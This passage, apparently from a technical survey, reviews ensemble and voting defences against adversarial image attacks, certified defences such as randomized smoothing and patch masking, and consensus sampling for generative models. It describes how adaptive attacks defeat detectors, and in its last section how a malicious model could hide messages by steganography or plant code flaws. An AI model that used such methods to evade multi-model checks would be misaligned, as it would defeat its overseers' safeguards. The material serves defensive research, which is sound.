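They started with 100 test images from each data set and kept those the classifier got right. The adaptive attacks defeated all three defences, and succeeded on every image against feature squeezing and the specialists. The table gives the average distortion, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change if the distortion on the defended system were spread evenly across the image.

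| Combined defence | Images | Distortion without defence | Distortion with defence | Even change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 | 17% |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 1.1% |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 | 9% |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.3% |

The defences did force attackers to use larger distortions. The specialists, for example, raised the necessary distortion by 81%. Even so, He and colleagues call all the distortions small. That is convincing for the photographs but less so for the digits, where an average change of 17% of the brightness range may well be visible.

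The attack on the specialists chose a random wrong class for each digit and looked for a change that made every relevant network vote for that class. All the resulting images received unanimous votes for the wrong class. With feature squeezing, the altered CIFAR-10 photographs produced more agreement than the originals. The largest difference between predictions averaged 0.168 for the altered photographs and 0.225 for the originals, so a stricter threshold would have rejected more originals than altered photographs.

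The distortions are upper limits on what an attacker needs, because a better search might find smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, fooling the defence that only reduces the number of colours seemed to require a distortion of 0.945, but an attack beat the combined defence with a distortion of 0.601. An image that passes the combined check will usually also fool the classifier when its colours are reduced, so the attack on colour reduction alone must have missed many smaller changes.

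He et al. suspected that the three separately developed detectors added so little protection because attacks transferred between them. They altered images to evade one detector and measured how often the same images evaded the others.

| Images made to evade | Also evaded Gong's detector | Also evaded Metzen's detector | Also evaded Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
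| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Adding Feinman's detector to either of the other two helped very little, since images that evaded one of those nearly always evaded Feinman's too. Attacks transferred less often between the other two, but the combination still failed because the attacker could target all three detectors at once.

### The case for many weak defences

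In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) agreed that small sets of weak defences are easy to circumvent and proposed much larger, more varied sets. Each member of their framework, Athena, transforms the image, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, and then classifies the result. An alteration that still fools a classifier after one transformation may not do so after another. The team built 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100. Athena can combine the members by majority vote or by averaging their outputs, but neither method includes an option to abstain.

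The Athena defence was first tested against attackers who did not know it existed. Under one such attack on CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen member was wrong on 52% of the altered photographs, while averaging the outputs of all 22 members reduced this to 35%. In a second test, the attacker trained a substitute network on Athena's answers and altered images to fool the substitute. At one attack strength, 72% of these images fooled an undefended network and 60% fooled a 12-member version of Athena.

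The third test gave the attacker full knowledge of the 22 members and the majority vote. The attack altered each of 500 photographs step by step until it fooled enough members or reached a distortion limit. When the limit was 5% of the image's magnitude, only 7.4% of the altered photographs fooled the vote. When it was 27.5%, the share rose to 71.8%, and each of these photographs fooled an average of 18 members. A rule requiring 20 matching votes, for example, might have refused many of these images, but Meng and colleagues did not test one. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) gives an example of the same weakness in a much smaller ensemble, where a vote among three digit classifiers failed under two of six attacks because those attacks fooled most of the members.

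Meng and colleagues argue that strong attacks on Athena need a lot of computation and are easy to detect. The strongest took about 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as an attack that ignored the defence. That would matter to someone attacking millions of images but not to someone who needs only one. In a similar test with digits, an additional detector caught 89.8% of the altered images, but the attacker was trying to fool only the vote. The detector was also adapted from Feinman's, which He and colleagues had already defeated.

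The low success rate at small distortions is also weak evidence, because the attack built its changes from the fast gradient sign method, which He and colleagues warn can fail where slower, more thorough searches succeed. Athena's designers tried a second attack that optimised one change against many members at once. It succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more members, even without larger changes to the image.

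### Ensemble everything everywhere

Some defences try to limit each member's influence instead of abstaining when members disagree. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes such a defence, built from a single network. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. The members are simple classifiers attached to different layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still respond mainly to the dog.

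Averaging the members' raw scores would let one member with a very high score for the wrong class outweigh the rest. Suppose four members give "dog" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 0, while a fifth gives "dog" 0 and "car" 30. The averages are 4 for "dog" and 6 for "car", so the ensemble returns "car". To prevent this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine the scores with a rule called CrossMax, which has three steps.

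1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that its first choice has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score among the members, or the median if the members are separate networks, and return the class with the highest result.

In the example, the first step gives four members a score of 0 for "dog" and −5 for "car", and the fifth −30 for "dog" and 0 for "car". The second step changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The third-highest scores are 0 for "dog" and −5 for "car", so the ensemble returns "dog". The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. One extreme score has little influence, but an attacker who fools three of the five members can still change the answer. Like a majority vote,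 CrossMax always returns a class.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed an attacker to change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, their best models without adversarial training (training on images altered by an attack) classified 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. These results were comparable to those of the best existing defences, most of which rely on adversarial training. They also noted that attacks on their network produced changes that people could interpret, such as features of the target class, and took this as a sign of robustness.

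In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) suspected that the attacks had been failing for another reason, known as gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient erratic can cause them to miss a successful change even when one lies nearby. To check for this, the researchers modified the network so that every image was guaranteed to have a nearby adversarial example. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

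They traced the problem to the random noise and to CrossMax itself. They therefore made adversarial examples for a version of the network that averaged its members' scores, and they averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise. They then tested these examples on the real defence. The table shows the percentage of 100 test images that the defence still classified correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
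|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer standard attack | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, made against plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure starts from 62% instead of 72% because Zhang and colleagues used the publicly released training code, and the larger models behind the original result were not available. Much of the drop came from images that misled the average of the same members, which usually misled CrossMax too, so CrossMax had mainly made successful attacks harder to find. Some of the successful attacks changed images in ways that resembled the target class, so interpretable changes are not reliable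 evidence of robustness.

In the first version of this evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The changes added up to as much as ten times the limit. After Fort found the bug, the researchers corrected their results and added those of a second team that had been testing the defence independently. The researchers now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. The error shows that reported attacks need to be checked as carefully as reported defences, although the corrected attack still defeats this defence on most images.

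### A driving study in which suppressing disagreement did not help

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for disagreement. It studies programs that find objects in images from a car's camera. An attacker can keep such a program from detecting a stop sign by attaching a printed patch to the sign. The defence, also called AdROD, uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each frame and gives each detector its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled within small blocks.

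The main version of AdROD uses disagreement among its ten detectors as a reason to keep a detection. An ordinary detector discards low-confidence candidates because many are false alarms. Wu and colleagues found that the ten detectors tended to score false alarms consistently but to disagree about real objects hidden by a patch. For each frame, AdROD therefore considers the confident detections and the ten low-confidence candidates whose scores vary most.

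The patch designed for an undefended detector succeeded on 72.8% of stop-sign images without a defence and on 19.5% with AdROD. Varying the detectors and shuffling the pixels reduced attack success much more together than separately. In an earlier version of the system that kept every detection, attack success was 61.3% with varied detectors alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

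Wu and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the whole system except for the random numbers in use. These attackers generated their own sample detectors and designed a patch to hide the sign from all of them. The best patch succeeded on 25.7% of images. The researchers then added a penalty for disagreement among the sample detectors, so that the patch would also suppress the signal AdROD relies on. All six penalty weights they tried, from 0.1 to 100, made the attack less successful. They attribute this to a conflict between hiding the sign and making the detectors respond alike.

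This penalty did not improve this attack, but that doesn't mean disagreement is hard to suppress. A patch that hides the sign from every detector gives them all low scores, which removes most of the disagreement even without the penalty. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to avoid extra terms like this penalty unless they are necessary, because such terms can make a good attack harder to find. Bagnall and colleagues had a similar result on CIFAR-10, where adding agreement to the attack's goals barely changed the share of undetected errors. That ensemble was clearly not secure, since about half of all images were undetected errors either way.

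The search for a patch also seems to have missed better ones. The penalty experiment used only two sample detectors, because a patch designed with ten had succeeded on just 15.3% of images. An attacker with ten detectors can ignore eight of them, so having more should not be a disadvantage. But the patches designed with ten did much worse even against the undefended detector (22.2% versus 62.1%). A better search might succeed more often against AdROD too.

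AdROD's attackers also faced restrictions that He and colleagues' attackers did not. They could change only a patch rather than every pixel, and they could not know which detectors the car would generate for the next frame. If the random numbers stay secret, this is an advantage over a fixed ensemble, because the attack must transfer to detectors the attacker has never seen. The results support AdROD against patches that hide real objects, but the study did not test attacks that create false ones. Ruling out a stronger patch would require a proof, which is available for some systems that vote over noisy or masked copies of an image.

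## Voting over noisy or masked copies of one input

A defence that withstands every attack its designers tried may still fail against a stronger one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can make the system return a different answer for a given input. In several certified defences, one network classifies many altered copies of the same image, and each result counts as a vote. The system abstains if the vote is too close or the results differ. A proof is possible because the designer knows exactly how the copies differ, which is not true of separately trained networks.

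### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, a network classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added to its pixels, and the system returns the class with the most votes. Other researchers proposed the method first, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support.

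The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, called the noise level. Distance between images means the distortion that He and colleagues measured, the root of the summed squared pixel changes. Suppose the network would assign class A to a share of at least $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p_A$ is above one half. Then A also wins the vote for every image closer to the original than

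$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a noise level of 0.5 and a share of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could use up that distance by changing every colour value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255, or a single value by 163 levels.

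The proof considers the worst network that fits the observed share. The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image, and altering the image by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud by $d$. Class A loses the most votes if a flat boundary separates it from the other classes and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. Even then, A's share is still

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

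In the example, a change of 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, at which point A could lose its majority. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size or design.

The system can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it has to estimate the share from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used the following procedure.

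1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the leading class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. Abstain if the bound is not above one half. Otherwise, return the candidate and the radius that the bound gives.

Certifying a large radius takes many votes, even when they are unanimous. At a noise level of 0.5, a unanimous vote among 100 copies certifies a radius of 0.75, while a unanimous vote among 100,000 certifies about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 photographs would take more than 1,500 hours on such hardware.

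A user who needs an answer but no radius can use fewer copies. The system then returns the leading class only if its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. At a noise level of 0.25, it refused 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of these refusals were therefore due to too few copies rather than unfamiliar photographs.

An attacker can cause abstentions despite the certificate. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the top two classes almost tied. The correct class still leads, but by too little for the system to confirm from a limited sample, so it abstains.

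### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certificate for at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence worked on such large images. They had to train the network on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% at a noise level of 0.25 to 44% at a noise level of 1.

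Later systems remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to reconstruct pictures from noise, before classifying the cleaned copy. The cleaned copies still differ somewhat from real photographs, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that produced especially misleading cleaned copies and trained the classifier on those (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for their method, a 2022 diffusion method and the original system.

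| Certified radius | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so the improvement over the 2022 method at a radius of 0.5 is six photographs. The improvement since 2019 is much larger, but part of it comes from better classifiers.

The certified radii are still small compared with the changes many attack studies allow. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. The attacks on *Ensemble everything everywhere* could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, which can move a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of up to 1.74.

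*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0. The paper measures distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so a given radius covers fewer altered images, and these figures are not comparable with results that use other distance measures. The method also uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

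### Certificates for wrong answers and unfamiliar images

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image will not alter the answer, but not that the answer is right. A program that returns "apple" for every image has an infinite true radius, because no change to the image alters its answer. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers only because the researchers know the correct labels of their test images, whereas an operator does not know those of new images.

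A certificate also doesn't show that an image resembles the training data. Suppose the fruit classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a tennis ball photograph "apple". At a noise level of 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16, almost twice the radius for a real apple whose noisy copies are labeled correctly 90% of the time. An operator who judged reliability by the radius would therefore trust the tennis ball's label more than the apple's.

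*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that gives an altered image a wrong label with a large certified radius. The alterations exceed the original image's certified radius but are hard for a person to notice. The new certificate is mathematically valid, since changes within the new radius would not alter the wrong label.

Certifying an OOD detector requires a separate guarantee. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses randomized smoothing to calculate a guaranteed minimum AUROC for the detector when an attacker makes limited changes to the input. This guarantee depends on the detector's performance on particular sets of unfamiliar images, so it does not ensure that the detector will recognise a new kind.

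The theorem that guarantees stability assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a simple classifier for which this rounding leads to false certificates.

### Voting among retrained models

A similar vote can test whether an answer depends on chance differences in training. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) addresses the concern that a bank could retrain its credit model with different random starting values and reach different decisions about the same applicants. A selective ensemble consists of several models trained by the same procedure and returns a class only if that class's lead over the runner-up passes a statistical test.

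The test treats each vote for one of the two leading classes as a coin toss. The ensemble abstains if a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven more than 5% of the time. Five fair tosses all match with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, so an ensemble of five models abstains on every input, even when all five agree. If only two classes receive votes, an ensemble of ten models needs at least nine matching votes to return a class, and an ensemble of twenty needs at least fifteen.

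The guarantee concerns the class that most models would return if one could repeat the training indefinitely. On any given input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a different class. The votes on that input are independent because each model comes from its own random draw. Shared errors are cases in which the most common answer is itself wrong, so they do not violate this assumption. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a training procedure may consistently misclassify some inputs.

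They tested the method on seven datasets. The table's second column gives the share of test cases on which at least two of 24 single models disagreed. These models differed only in their random starting values, and there were fewer of them for the two image datasets, Fashion MNIST and colon tissue. The selective error in the last column is derived from the reported accuracy and refusal rates.

| Dataset | Single models disagree | Refused by 10 models | Refused by 20 models | Selective error, 20 models |
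|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Income of adults | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 15.0% |
| Epileptic seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Warfarin doses | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| Taiwanese credit defaults | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Colon tissue | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 6.1% |

No two selective ensembles of ten or more models returned different classes for the same test case. This also held in a separate test where the models differed only by the removal of one training example. But this consistency did little for accuracy: on data for warfarin, a blood thinner, an ordinary vote among 20 models was wrong on 31.2% of cases, and the selective ensemble was wrong on 30.9% of the cases it answered. Retraining would rarely change those wrong recommendations. By the same reasoning, if nearly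 every model trained on cats and dogs labels an aeroplane a cat, a selective ensemble will consistently do so too.

### Masking a patch

The patch attacks on AdROD altered only one part of an image, and this restriction allows a different kind of proof. Suppose a sticker on a photograph of a cat makes a network classify the cat as a truck. Covering the sticker with a grey square would remove the attacker's influence on the result, but the sticker's location is unknown. The system therefore makes many copies of the photograph, each with the square in a different place. The designer chooses the places so that any sticker up to a certain size is completely covered in at least one copy.

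In the simplest version, the system refuses the image if the prediction for any masked copy differs from the prediction for the unmasked image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give a general proof. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the image with the patch, and $M$ a mask that covers the whole patch. The two images differ only under the mask, so their masked copies are identical:

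$$x'_M = x_M.$$

Suppose the network classifies every masked copy of the original correctly, as $y$. It then also returns $y$ for $x'_M$. If it returns a different class for $x'$, the two predictions differ and the system refuses the image. If it returns $y$ for $x'$, the prediction is correct. An attacker can therefore make the system refuse the image but cannot make it return a wrong class, even with complete knowledge of the network.

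The proof requires that the attacker use a single patch, of a shape known in advance and no larger than the designer planned for. It also requires that the classifier label every masked copy of the original image correctly. If it mislabels even one, the guarantee no longer holds, because an attacker could put the patch exactly where that mask lies and try to make all the other predictions match the error.

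*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) used overlapping masks to allow for occasional errors. To protect 28-by-28-pixel images of digits against patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels, it moved a 7-by-7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, producing 484 masked copies. Nine neighbouring masks, in a three-by-three block, each cover any given patch completely. A block votes for a class only if its nine predictions agree, and the system refuses the image if two blocks vote for different classes. A single error in a block therefore removes the block's vote without causing a refusal.

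The system certifies an image if every block votes for the same class. Wherever the attacker puts a patch, one block remains unaffected and still votes for that class, so the system refuses if any block votes for another class. If a block does not vote, an attacker might put the patch there and change all the other votes without causing any disagreement. Instead of requiring unanimity within a block, the final version drops the lowest of the nine scores and applies a threshold to the average confidence of the rest. The network must also be trained on masked images, because the defence hardly worked without this.

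### The cost in refused images

The confidence threshold in Minority Reports determines how many blocks vote. When more blocks vote, a patch can escape detection in fewer places, but unaltered images also produce contradictions more often. For each setting, the table gives the share of unaltered images that the system answers correctly and the share that it both answers correctly and certifies.

| Images | Fewest blocks vote | Intermediate setting | Most blocks vote |
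|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 43.8% | 90.6% / 62.1% | 78.8% / 77.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 93.9% / 42.0% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 85.4% / 84.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% / 64.2% | 99.0% / 75.8% | 95.1% / 94.9% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the certified share from 43.8% to 77.6% cost almost 14 percentage points of correct answers on images that nobody had altered.

Classifying every masked copy also takes a lot of computation. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduced this by masking the network's features instead of the image. It used a network in which each feature depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can affect only a limited number of neighbouring features. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each feature depends on an area $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring areas are $s$ pixels apart, the mask must be $\lceil (p+r-1)/s \rceil$ features wide. For a 32-pixel patch with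 $r = 33$ and $s = 8$, that is 8 features. The network computes the features once and reuses them for every mask, so the method needed only about a hundredth of the computation that Minority Reports did.

PatchGuard++ rejects an image only if a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and the masked prediction's confidence exceeds a threshold. Xiang and Mittal tested it against patches covering 2% of the image. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it classified 96.1% of unaltered photographs correctly and certified 91.8%. On all 1,000 classes, the figures fell to 60.9% and 39.0%, partly because the method uses networks with small receptive fields, which are weaker classifiers.

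Zhou and colleagues later compared several masking rules on ImageNet, using one stronger network for all of them, which classified 82.5% of photographs correctly. Their rule, HiCert, rejects an image if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or matches it with confidence below a threshold. HiCert can therefore certify some images that the network misclassifies under a mask, provided the network's confidence in those errors is low. If an attacker puts a patch under such a mask, the mask hides the patch and the low-confidence prediction stays the same, so HiCert rejects the image whether or not that prediction matches the unmasked one.

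The next table gives results for patches 32 pixels wide. The certified shares are percentages of all photographs and include only those that the network classifies correctly.

| Refusal rule | Certified | Certified and answered | Correct predictions refused | Wrong predictions accepted | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 15.3% |
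| Unanimity | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 8.7% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 6.1% | 2.5% |

With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every photograph the network gets right, but refuses almost half of them even when no patch is present. Certified accuracy is misleading here, because a system that refused every image would certify them all. The third column is more useful to an operator who needs answers, and HiCert does worse than unanimity on that measure. HiCert is better for a checkpoint where staff can inspect refused images and a wrong answer would be dangerous.

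The unanimity rule also accepted 37.9% of the photographs that the network misclassified without any attack, because covering small parts of them one at a time did not change the network's mistake. The rule would also accept a photograph of a tennis ball if the network classified it as an apple under every mask.

McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many images without a certificate are safe, since their analysis assumes that the attacker controls every prediction the patch can influence. Zhou and colleagues tested how vulnerable such images are by attacking the unanimity rule with 32-pixel patches. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded on almost all the photographs with at least one wrong masked prediction. On a set of road signs that the network classified very accurately, they succeeded on more than a quarter of such images. McCoyd and colleagues may be right about easy images, but an operator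 should not assume that an uncertified image is safe.

All these rules let an attacker force a refusal. That may be acceptable at a staffed checkpoint but not in a car that must read a road sign immediately. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that always returns a prediction. When a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one, the system adds a second mask in every possible position. If the prediction stays the same throughout, the first mask has probably removed the patch, and the system returns that prediction. The proof requires the classifier to predict the correct class under every pair of masks, which is a stricter condition than for detection alone. The defence certified about 60% of ImageNet photographs, while Minority Reports reached 74.3% with its most cautious setting.

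Researchers normally calculate these certificates for unaltered test images whose labels they know, but an operator receives images that may already contain a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that the usual PatchCleanser-style check can never certify an image whose patch has changed the network's prediction, even if the original image would have passed. The check fails because covering the patch restores the original prediction, which contradicts the prediction for the patched image. Their system applies up to four masks at once and can certify the recovered label of some patched images. Its certified accuracy was 35.1% on ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide.

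## Consensus among generative models that may refuse to answer

Image classifiers can easily agree because they choose from a short list of classes. Generative models have so many possible outputs that two of them almost never produce the same long text, so a consensus rule that required identical outputs would refuse nearly every request. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) instead compare the probabilities that several models assign to a single candidate output. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, tends to return outputs that enough of the models could have produced, and it abstains if it finds none within a fixed number of attempts.

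### Why counting votes fails for long outputs

Suppose two identical language models each write a 100-word answer, choosing at random between two equally good alternatives for every word. The probability that they write the same text is only $2^{-100}$, even though they agree completely about what a good answer is. Voting still works for short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but long answers that don't match exactly are no evidence of disagreement.

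Some researchers have therefore replaced exact matching with a looser comparison. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) has a language model read all the responses and pick the one most consistent with the others. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group similar responses, and return the one nearest the centre of the largest group. Compared with picking a response at random, this raised accuracy by up to 17 percentage points on mathematics problems and up to 4 points on programming tasks. Having a language model choose the response often gave worse results with more responses.

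Both methods always return one of the responses and judge it by its content. Kalai and colleagues consider dangers that nobody can find by examining the content. A malicious model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking image (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Some forms of steganography cannot be detected by any practical test of the output.

The models' probabilities can reveal a hidden message that is not apparent from the output. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Some image models work the same way. A model that hides a particular message concentrates its probability on outputs containing that message, so it assigns its own output a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

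### The pointwise median

If two models independently produce the same output, returning it is reasonable even if one is malicious, because the other produced it too. Kalai and colleagues extend this reasoning to an output that only one model has produced. If a second model would have produced it with nearly the same probability, returning it is hardly riskier than using the second model alone.

With more than two models, one could weight each output by the median of the probabilities that the models assign to it, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one. This is the pointwise median. A malicious minority has limited influence on it, just as a few extreme numbers have limited influence on an ordinary median. The protection depends on how much the safe models have in common. For a set $S$ of models, Kalai and colleagues define the overlap as

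$$\Delta(S) = \sum_y \min_{i \in S} p_i(y),$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ produces the output $y$. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no possible output in common. If the safe models are a majority, the risk of an unsafe output from the pointwise median is at most the sum of their individual risks divided by their overlap.

This guarantee is useless when the overlap is small. Suppose one safe model outputs A 99% of the time, another outputs B 99% of the time, and each outputs an unsafe V the remaining 1%. A third, malicious model always outputs V. The median probability is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.01 for V, so after rescaling, the combined system always returns V. A system that could abstain would not have to rescale such a small amount of agreement into certainty.

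Rescaling is also hard to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible output. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) approximate it by generating several partial texts at once and repeatedly replacing the less promising ones. They tested several rules for combining pairs of models or prompts. Using the lower of the two probabilities, or their product, favours text that is likely under both members. These two rules were generally more accurate than averaging, whose expected accuracy is the mean of the two members' accuracies. But the combined system always answers, so even if its average accuracy is good, it can still produce a bad output when that is the only kind the members share.

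### The algorithm

Consensus sampling can abstain and does not require summing over all outputs. The operator supplies $k$ models, the number $s$ of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. The operator does not need to specify which models are safe.

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it generate a candidate $y$.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from smallest to largest: $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$.
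3. Return $y$ with probability
$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}.$$
4. Otherwise, discard $y$ and start again. After $R$ rounds without an answer, abstain.

The numerator is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities, and the denominator is the mean of all $k$. If all the models give $y$ the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm returns $y$ at once. If only a few models are likely to produce $y$, the ratio is close to zero.

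Suppose two safe models each produce A half the time and B half the time, and a third model always produces V. The operator sets $s = 2$ and $R = 3$. The sorted probabilities for A are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the mean of the two smallest is 1/4 and the mean of all three is 1/3. The algorithm therefore accepts A with probability $(1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4$. The same holds for B. For V the sorted probabilities are 0, 0 and 1, so the mean of the two smallest is zero and the algorithm never accepts it.

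In each round, the algorithm draws A or B with probability 2/3 and then accepts it with probability 3/4, so each round has a 1/2 chance of producing an answer. The algorithm abstains if all three rounds fail, which happens with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Picking a model at random would return V a third of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the number of models assumed to be safe.

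| Models assumed safe ($s$) | Returns A or B | Returns V | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

With $s = 1$, the third model can block every answer by giving A and B zero probability. With $s = 3$, the ratio is always 1, so the algorithm returns the output of a random model.

The case $s = 1$ resembles an earlier method for preventing copyright infringement. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then weight each output by the lower of its two probabilities. If each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise behaves like the other, the combined system never outputs either text. Neither model is adversarial in this setting,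 so it matters less that one model can block every answer.

### Why the risk is limited

The main theorem is that consensus sampling returns an unsafe output with probability at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

1. The chance of drawing a particular $y$ in one round is the mean of all $k$ probabilities, which is also the denominator of the acceptance ratio. Multiplying the two cancels this mean, so a round returns $y$ with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities.
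2. Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs, and take the $s$ models least likely to produce something in $U$. For each $y$ in $U$, the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities is at most the mean over these $s$ models, since no other choice of $s$ probabilities has a lower mean than the smallest ones.
3. Adding this up over every $y$ in $U$ shows that one round returns an unsafe output with a probability no higher than the average risk of those $s$ models.
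4. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the total probability is at most $R$ times as high.

Let $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$ be the individual models' risks, sorted from smallest to largest. The probability $q(U)$ that the algorithm returns an unsafe output then satisfies

$$q(U) \le R\,\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_s}{s}.$$

The other $k - s$ models can behave in any way. The inequality also holds for every set $U$ at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance or recognise an unsafe output. If each safe model in the example produced V 1% of the time, and A and B equally often otherwise, the theorem would limit the risk to 3%, while the actual risk would be about 1.7%.

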